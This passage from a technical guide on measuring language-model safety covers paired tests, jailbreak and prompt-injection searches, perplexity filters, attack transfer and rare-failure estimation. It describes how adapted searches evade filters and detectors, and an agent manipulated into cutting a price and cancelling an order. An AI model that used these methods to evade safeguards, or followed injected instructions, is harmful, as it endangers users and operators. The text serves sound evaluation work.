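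Model-written prompts in the right categories can still be worded in ways that no user would choose. People should read a random sample of them, and the evaluator should run a smaller set of real requests through the same test. If the failure rates differ clearly, the model-written set is a poor substitute for real requests. Letting another model pick the most realistic prompts is risky, because the preference for model-written text that Laurito and colleagues found might lead it to pick the ones that sound most like a model.

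### A paired example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent acts as safely on reports written by another model as on reports written by people. The figures here are invented. The evaluator prepares 1,000 scenarios, each with a human-written and a machine-written version of the same report. Both versions contain the same facts, have about the same length and reach the agent through the same tool. In 12 scenarios the agent fails only with the machine-written report, and in 3 it fails only with the human-written one. The difference in failure rates is

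$$\frac{12-3}{1000} = 0.009$$

or 0.9 percentage points. For the 15 scenarios with different outcomes, the exact McNemar test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=12}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{15} = \frac{2\,(455+105+15+1)}{32{,}768} \approx 0.035$$

The difference is therefore fairly unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.7 points.

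The evaluator should report both failure rates as well as the difference, because the p-value is the same however many scenarios failed in both versions. If none did, the rates are 1.2% and 0.3%, and machine-written reports quadruple the risk. If 200 did, the rates are 21.2% and 20.3%, and the agent's high failure rate on both versions is a much bigger problem than the effect of who wrote the report.

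The result supports a claim like "In these scenarios, this version of the agent failed slightly more often when model X had written the report." It doesn't cover reports by other models, or logs and other tool output. The cause of the difference is still unknown, and could be vocabulary, layout or a more confident tone. The failure rate in the test can be used to estimate the rate in deployment only if the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will read there.

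Even the narrow claim is fragile. If one of the 12 failures were a judging error, the split would be 11 to 3 and the p-value would rise to 0.057, so it is worth having a person read all 15 transcripts. If the evaluator had compared three writer models and found a difference for only this one, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below 0.017.

The test also assumes that the scenarios are independent, which is doubtful if the evaluator generated them from a few templates. Żatuchin's reanalysis shows how much dependence between results can affect a test. In an analysis of individual choices, the models' preference for their own text appeared highly significant, even after adjusting for repeated choices about the same item. But the results varied between pairings of writer and chooser by more than chance in the individual choices would explain, and a test that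 treated each pairing as a single result gave a p-value of 0.14. If nine of the 12 failures came from one template, the evaluator would have learned mostly about that template, and should repeat the comparison on new scenarios built from different ones.

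## Testing with inputs found by optimization

A paired test covers only the variants that the evaluator thought of. A search can go further because it uses the model's responses to decide what to try next. A single failure would refute a worst-case claim, and a search is a natural way to look for one. A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret.

### What a search consists of

A search needs a score, a set of allowed changes and a budget. Starting from a request $x$, it tries to find

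$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} s(\tilde{x}) \quad \text{with at most } B \text{ queries to the model}$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of changed inputs that the rules allow and $s(\tilde{x})$ measures how close the model comes to failing on $\tilde{x}$. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most such searches as a loop. The search proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates how it makes new proposals.

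The simplest score records only whether the model failed. If every early candidate scores zero, though, there is no basis for choosing which ones to build on. Most searches therefore use a partial score, such as the probability of a chosen opening phrase or another model's rating from 1 to 10. Partial scores can be misleading. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the search produced inputs that repeated a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. These inputs scored high but revealed nothing about the defense being tested. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

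Optimization methods differ in how large a change they allow. *AutoRISE* (2026) distinguishes among searches that swap single tokens (such as GCG), searches that use a language model to rewrite the whole prompt, and searches that build up a library of strategies. Its own method rewrites the program that generates the attacks.

The rules can also limit which parts of the input can be changed. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to override what its user or developer wants. When attacking an agent, GPT-Red could edit only one tool result or a few unprotected files, since a real attacker would rarely control more. Automatic checks rejected attempts that broke the rules. In separate tasks about harmful requests, the checks also rejected messages that didn't resemble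 a plausible conversation.

The number of queries varies widely between searches. With its standard settings, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues stopped one of their own searches after 800 queries, and it was often far more successful than GCG.

### What a failed search shows

In early 2023, the available optimization searches rarely got safety-trained chat models to produce toxic text. The better of two searches succeeded at most 8% of the time on the Vicuna model. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether the success rates were low because the models were robust or because the searches were weak.

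Researchers used the small model GPT-2 to test whether search methods could find inputs that were known to exist. They took pieces of text from Wikipedia and tried up to a million short token sequences in front of each, recording which token the model produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text can make the model produce a closing bracket instead. In each test case, a search method had to make the model produce one of these rare outputs, which brute force had already triggered.

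The better search solved 11.1% of the cases, and the other solved 3.1%. When they could change ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failed searches were not evidence of robustness, and conjectured that better searches would succeed. Later results support this. In a 2025 study described below, the strongest search got harmful answers from a version of Vicuna for 98% of requests.

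An evaluator can calibrate a current search in the same way, by planting failures and counting how many it finds. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a bad input exists within the rules. If the search finds 11% of planted failures, then a failed search should lower that estimate only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.89}{0.5 \times 0.89 + 0.5} \approx 47\%$$

If the search finds 90% of planted failures, the estimate falls to about 9%. Both calculations assume that real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, which is hard to check.

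A model can also resist one search and fail under another. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) used GCG to look for strings that would make Llama2-13B-Chat answer harmful requests, but the strings raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. In the 2025 study, a different search succeeded on 96% of requests to the same model. Meade and colleagues had a harder task because they needed one string to work on 25 requests at once, while the other search treated each request separately and started from a prewritten template. Still, a developer who had run only the first search could easily have concluded that the model was robust.

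### Measuring resemblance to human text

Many optimized inputs look like gibberish, and a developer might reasonably object that nobody would type them. The developer could limit the safety claim to inputs that resemble human text, but testing that claim requires a way to measure the resemblance, such as perplexity.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, use a simple version based on pairs of neighboring tokens. They estimate the probability of a token $w_n$ after the token $w_{n-1}$ by counting how often $w_{n-1}$ occurs in a large collection of text and how often $w_n$ comes next. They add one to every count so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

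$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Suppose six of the pairs have a probability of 1/100 and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion. Then

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(100^6 \times 10^9\right)^{1/7} = \left(10^{21}\right)^{1/7} = 1{,}000$$

Boreiko and colleagues set their cutoff at 38,276, so this window passes easily. Each further pair whose probability drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion multiplies the perplexity by ten. A window with two such pairs has a perplexity of 10,000 and passes, while one with three reaches 100,000 and fails. The filter slides the window along the whole input and rejects the input if any window exceeds the cutoff, so it lets through an odd name or a typing error but stops a run of random tokens.

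The counts come from a trillion tokens of text, including web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and code. 99.9% of real text passes the cutoff. Counting sequences longer than pairs made the filter worse, because most long sequences never occur even in that much text. Since the counts don't depend on the model being tested, the same cutoff applies to every model, and anyone can look up which pair caused a rejection.

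### Searches that stay under the cutoff

Boreiko and colleagues ran five searches against ten open models, using 300 harmful requests and a system prompt that told the models to be safe. They first ran each search without the filter, then applied the filter to the inputs the search had found, and then changed the search to keep only candidates that passed. The table shows the average share of requests that got a harmful answer.

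| Search | No filter | Filter applied afterward | Search adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS (random token changes) | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG (guided token changes) | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (evolving prompts) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the request) | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST (adds likely tokens) | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter stopped every input that PRS had found, so a developer who tested it only on those inputs would have reported complete success. When PRS searched only for inputs that met the cutoff, it still averaged 82% success, down from 89%. The last three searches produce more natural text by design, and the filter hardly affected them, but they succeeded much less often even without it.

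Results varied by model, which the averages don't show. The adapted PRS did worse than the free version on Llama2-7B (63% against 82%), but about the same on Llama3.1-8B (96% against 97%). The models had at most 13 billion parameters and are now old. The AI judge also missed 18% of the answers that people had marked as harmful in a sample of 2,000, so some of the success rates may be too low.

A text can pass the filter without looking human-written. For Llama2-7B, adapting the search to the filter reduced the median word-pair perplexity of its inputs from about 12 million to 36,045, only just under the cutoff.

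A stricter cutoff gives more protection. When the filter passed only 95% of ordinary text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama2-7B in a test of 50 requests. But no perplexity cutoff would stop fluent requests like those Golchin and Wetter produced by removing alarming words. A naturalness filter narrows the gap between average-case and worst-case behavior but doesn't guarantee worst-case behavior. A later section covers proofs that apply to every input in a set.

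Filters can instead use the perplexity that a language model assigns to the text. Against such a filter on Llama2-7B, PRS succeeded on 62% of those 50 requests, the same rate as against word-pair counts, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues warn that people could mistake this extra computation for robustness. An evaluator with little compute would measure a lower success rate, while an attacker with more would succeed just as often but take longer.

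### Choosing the search

The search should allow the same inputs that the claim covers. If a product accepts any text, a search restricted to natural text leaves most of its possible inputs untested. If the product includes a perplexity filter, the search should run with the filter on. Running it again with the filter off shows how much of the safety comes from the filter.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. When they adapted their search for attacks to each defense, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of them. The table shows some of their results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

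| Defense | Fixed attack | Adapted search | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| MELON, which compares two runs | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The fixed attack makes MELON and PIGuard look perfect, but it also never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* also notes that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

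**Access.** Nasr and colleagues distinguish searches that have access to the model's internals, only to the probabilities of its outputs, or only to the text it produces. Searches also differ in what information they are given about the defense. One defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, a search given no information about this method succeeded 76% of the time, and one told how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the defense. An evaluator who does the same will measure a higher failure rate than most real attackers would achieve, but the result will still apply if the defense's design leaks.

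**Budget.** A curve of success against number of queries is the most informative result, because it shows whether success was still rising when the search stopped. How the search uses its queries also matters. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that learned from each attempt did better than one that made the same number of independent attempts. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but its results varied a lot between runs, so several fresh starts may work better than one long run. Meade and colleagues, who found that two of their three strings for Llama2-13B-Chat produced no harmful answers, recommend reporting the number of runs.

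A search can also waste its budget by finding the same weakness repeatedly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore sets explicit requirements for the budget, the diversity of the inputs, and the range of failures they cover.

### What a filter costs ordinary users

The 99.9% figure for the word-pair filter describes mostly English text. The filter rejected only one of Boreiko and colleagues' 300 harmful requests in English, but when they translated the requests, it rejected 68.7% in Finnish, 37.7% in French, 29% in German, and none in Chinese or Korean. Because the filter responds only to wording, it would presumably reject harmless Finnish messages at a similar rate. A product that used it would be nearly useless to many Finnish speakers.

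The counts include a large collection of code, so code is less likely to exceed the cutoff than rare file formats, encoded data or long random identifiers.

Long inputs are a bigger problem for agents. If one in a thousand windows of ordinary text exceeds the cutoff, a short message will usually pass. But the median call in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, with 119,000 tokens of history, would contain about 119 such windows even if all its text were ordinary. A filter that rejected any input containing such a window would block nearly every call. Developers would have to raise the cutoff or filter only new text from untrusted sources, and the evaluator would then need to repeat the search under the new rule.

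Detectors trained to recognize attacks can also interfere with ordinary tasks. With one such detector, PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, about half as many as without it. Evaluators should therefore report both the attack's success rate and the share of harmless inputs that the detector blocks.

### Whether inputs transfer between models

An input found on one model may also work on another, which researchers call transfer. If this happens often, attackers can search on an open model, where they can see the internals, and use the inputs they find against a closed one. Evaluators could also save money by collecting successful inputs and replaying them on each new model.

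According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), it is well established that such inputs often transfer. The paper finds that they transfer more often when the request activates a model's internal refusal signal less strongly. Boreiko and colleagues found that strings optimized on Llama2-7B often worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and some large open models, though least often on Llama-3.1-405B.

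Meade and colleagues found that optimized strings transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models. Strings optimized on models with weaker safety training had almost no effect on the six models that developers had trained for safety with preference data (comparisons between better and worse answers). Strings didn't even transfer between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat. They reproduced an earlier, more optimistic result on the models it had used, so they attribute the difference to their wider range of models.

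Newer models show a similar pattern. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimized strings on the small model Qwen3-4B. The strings succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Attacks written by people may transfer between models better than attacks found by optimization. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, ran a contest that collected 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Over 60,000 succeeded, and they report that the attacks generalized across models. But when *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed human-written attacks on models they weren't written for, about 7% worked. That rose to 25% when the researchers removed protective instructions from the scenario. The kind of attack also mattered a great deal.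 Attacks that imitated the format of a trusted message or tool call worked 10% to 30% of the time, while encoded or disguised text worked only about 0.4%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyzes another contest, found strategies that transferred among its 13 models. It also published 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on no closed model. The organizers probably chose those attacks for release because they didn't transfer, so they provide little evidence about how common transfer is.

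An exact string of tokens found by optimization often depends on details of one model, while a strategy such as imitating a trusted message can work on many models. An input that transfers to a new model refutes a safety claim about that model as well as any other failure would, but an input that fails to transfer is only weak evidence for the claim. Replaying old inputs takes little effort and checks that old failures haven't returned, but a new model still needs its own search.

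### People compared with automated search

In 2025, people seemed to be ahead of automated search. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and compared the results with their automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

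In the latest result, by contrast, the automated attacker did better than people. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announces the system that Wallace and colleagues describe, reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios from a 2025 contest, compared with 13% for people. The target was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios.

Part of this gap comes from being able to practice on the target. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without trying it first, it did about as well as people, and it improved considerably once it could experiment. Human success was also measured differently in the two studies. The 13% seems to be the average success rate of individual human-written attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. A team of people would probably have done better than 13%, though that is unlikely to explain the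 whole difference.

Automated search for attacks has clearly improved. OpenAI's earlier *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes automated testers that mostly repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. More recently, GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. It also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

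Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it never tries. In the contest comparison, people had already defined the scenarios and goals. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as it uses for a production model's reinforcement learning, and keeps it internal. An outside evaluator's search will usually be weaker, so its failure to find an attack is weaker evidence of safety.

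A developer that trains a model on attacks found by one search also needs to test it with attacks found by a different search. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. On strong attacks and unfamiliar scenarios that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%. The 0.05% figure alone would therefore give a much too favorable picture of the model's resistance. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the held-out attacks hide in material the model reads and the researchers chose some of them for their strength.

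Developers also still use people to find attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a public prompt injection contest that ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week bounty for attacks on agents as customers use them. An evaluator with a limited budget could use automated search to try many variations within known scenarios, and pay people mainly to look for new scenarios.

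## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

A search can show that a failure exists, but not how often users will run into it. To estimate that rate, a developer usually tests a random sample of requests, but the sample will often contain no cases of a serious failure. Several methods can estimate the rates of failures too rare for deployment simulation to measure, and each depends on its own assumption about where the inputs come from.

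### What zero failures rule out

If the true failure rate is $p$, then $n$ independent tests will all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a system that passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. A service with a million requests a day could therefore have up to 1,000 failures a day. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats it under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful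 answers, and the broadest counts every answer that isn't a refusal, including gibberish.

Most public benchmarks have fewer than 3,000 requests. Kaur calculates that zero failures on AdvBench's 520 requests gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one in 174. A model that failed on average once in 1,000 requests would still get a perfect score on AdvBench 59% of the time. If it failed once in 100,000 requests, even a benchmark with 100,000 requests would miss the failure 37% of the time.

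Benchmarks are better at detecting common failures. If a model fails on 1% of requests, 299 tests will catch at least one failure 95% of the time, and seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined are that large. At lower failure rates, a result with no failures quickly becomes weaker evidence. Suppose the true rate is either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. Zero failures in 520 tests is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so that result barely helps distinguish them.

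The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many requests from one template, and a model that passes one will probably pass the others. A standard correction divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of requests per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 requests per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 tests are equivalent to only about 880 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur regards this correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation directly where it is large.

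Developers also need to say what they counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users. For attacks that adapt as they go, the right unit is the whole attempt, so a tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial.

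### Traffic from outside the tested distribution

The 0.1% bound applies only to requests from the tested distribution. Suppose that 99% of a product's traffic comes from that distribution and 1% is something else, such as encoded requests, on which nobody has tested the model. The failure rate on that 1% could be anything up to 100%, so the bound for all traffic is

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 100\% \approx 1.1\%$$

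At a million requests a day, that allows up to about 11,000 failures. Ten times as many tests of the old kind would lower the bound only to 1.01%, and no number of them could lower it below 1%. Kaur points out that, in general, finding no failures in testing puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the developer assumes some link between the two distributions.

Testing the missing 1% is far more effective. If the developer tested 300 random requests from that 1% and saw no failures, the failure rate there would be at most about 1%, and the bound for all traffic would fall to about 0.11%. The combined bound holds with at least 90% confidence rather than 95%, because either bound might be wrong.

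A failure rate of 100% is the worst case, and a developer may have good reason to expect a lower one. If paired tests suggested that the model fails on at most 5% of encoded requests, the overall bound would be about 0.15%. The developer could reasonably publish that estimate, as long as they also state the 5% assumption.

A developer also needs to estimate the 1% share, and can do so by checking a random sample of traffic for inputs of a kind that the tests left out. If 3,000 random requests contain none, the rule of three puts their share at 0.1% or less, but only for the period sampled.

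### Requests that fail only sometimes

The tests so far each used one request and one answer. But a deployed model's answers vary, so the same request can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test misses when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five open models the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks. They took each model's most likely answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers to the same request. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

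| Model | Most likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In these figures, a request counts if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced a harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of being counted. The risk from most of these requests is small for a person who asks once, but larger for someone who can ask thousands of times or for a company that receives the same request from thousands of people.

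As with repeated attacks, even rare judging errors add up over 10,000 answers. These errors probably don't explain most of the results, since the AI judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. But the judge could have made more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with 1,000 samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen.

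### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute and still misses failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) points out that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times daily.

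Importance sampling reduces the cost by sampling from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the difference. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to a certain request, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that a deliberately unsafe version of the model gives it. As before, $C(y)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,C(y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,C(y_i)$$

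where $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are answers sampled from the unsafe version. The ratio $p/q$ is the weight of an answer. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries and the unsafe version gives one half the time. Out of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version, about 500 will be harmful, with an average weight of two in a million. Adding up the weights and dividing by 1,000 gives one in a million, the correct rate. If the developer had sampled 1,000 answers from the original model, there would almost certainly have been no harmful ones to count.

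Angell and colleagues build the unsafe version by activation steering. They take the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples, and add it to the model's activations while it writes. To keep the unsafe version from drifting too far from the original, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

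#### When the weights go wrong

The method fails if the unsafe version rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original model produces. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The unsafe version fails in the first way half the time, but in the second only once in 100 million answers. A sample of 1,000 answers will almost certainly contain only failures of the first kind. The estimate will then be about one in a million, half the true rate, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. If a failure of the second kind did turn up, its weight would be 100, and the estimate would jump to about 10%, 50,000 times the true rate.

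Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They create the unsafe version by fine-tuning a copy of the model. To limit under-coverage, they penalize changes to the copy's token probabilities more heavily when the weights become too uneven. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't need examples of the failure to start with.

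Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as a certain token appearing in the output, with some as rare as one in a billion. For token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is a wide margin, but 128 ordinary samples would almost always have given an estimate of zero. The largest model they tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters, and checking whether a token appears is much easier than checking whether an answer is harmful.

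Liu and colleagues estimate failure rates without building an unsafe version of the model. The original model writes many answers in parallel, and their method pauses it at intervals. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, judging by the model's activations. It then copies answers in the small, risky groups and drops some from the large, harmless ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, if an unfinished answer with a weight of 1/100 becomes ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, though poor grouping makes it noisier. The developer can also reuse the same answers if the definition of failure changes.

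Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead move toward rare outputs by making a series of small changes to existing ones. They describe the field as "still in its infancy", and its methods give different results. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, they found no cases.

#### One request at a time

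These methods estimate the risk of one fixed request, but a small change in wording can greatly alter that risk. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, without trying to get around safeguards. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording.

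The smallest of these estimates are hard to trust, because the researchers' brute-force check of 10,000 samples can't confirm a rate of one in a million. The highest estimates are easier to check, and when the researchers sampled ordinary answers to those rewordings, they got harmful answers after fewer tries. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the next user who asks the same thing in different words.

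#### Reweighting old tests

Importance sampling also seems able to correct for a test set that doesn't match the deployment traffic. Here $q$ is the distribution of test inputs and $p$ is the distribution of traffic. If long conversations make up 2% of the tests but a third of the traffic, each long test conversation gets a weight of about 17 and each short one a weight of about 0.7. This works reasonably well if the long conversations in the test resemble the real ones.

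Reweighting fails completely for inputs that have zero probability under the tested distribution. If no encoded request could have appeared in the test, then $q(x)=0$ for every such request, and there are no results to reweight. The corrected estimate leaves these requests out, although they could be the 1% of traffic that raises the bound from 0.1% to 1.1%.

A garbled string found by a search adds almost nothing to the corrected estimate if ordinary users would never type it, because its probability $p(x)$ is practically zero. The estimate therefore supports only an average-case claim.

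### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A developer who can measure the risk of individual requests still has to estimate the risk of the millions that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by extrapolating from the riskiest requests in a test. For each request, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the behavior in question. This number is informative even if every answer in the test happened to be safe, because it distinguishes a request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer from one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

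They turn each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of requests that score above $\psi$. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer requests. In an invented example with 1,000 test requests, the line gives a score of −2.0 for the riskiest request in 100 and −1.5 for the riskiest in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then adds 0.5 to the riskiest request's score.

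| Riskiest request among | Score | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

The worst request the developer would have seen fails about 1% of the time, but the developer could expect a deployment 100 times larger to include one that fails 19% of the time.

#### How well the forecasts worked

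For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small subsets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

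Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes only a single pass through the model. The model could phrase the same information in many other ways, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per request and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In three out of four cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

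The same scores can also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, which is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of request $i$. This can be high even if no single request is very risky. With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, it is 63%.

#### The same distribution in the test and in deployment

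Jones and colleagues state that they assume the test and deployment distributions are equal, and that they study only the change in the number of requests. The assumption held in their experiments because they drew both sets from the same pool, which a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful had written from short instructions. The 86% figure therefore comes from machine-generated requests about 19 substances, with no change in wording, topic or user between test and deployment. The researchers hope that a product's past traffic will be representative enough for real forecasts, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

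Giving the test and deployment prompts the same distribution isn't always enough. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of the failing prompts, while a deployment with ten billion would include about 100. If the failing prompts are of a different kind from the rest, the highest test scores provide little information about them, and the line will be too low.

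Schwarzer and Niekum found such errors with real users' text. They measured the probability that a model's answer to WildChat prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They show that random noise alone usually makes this kind of forecast too high, so the consistent underestimates probably come from the shape of the data. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

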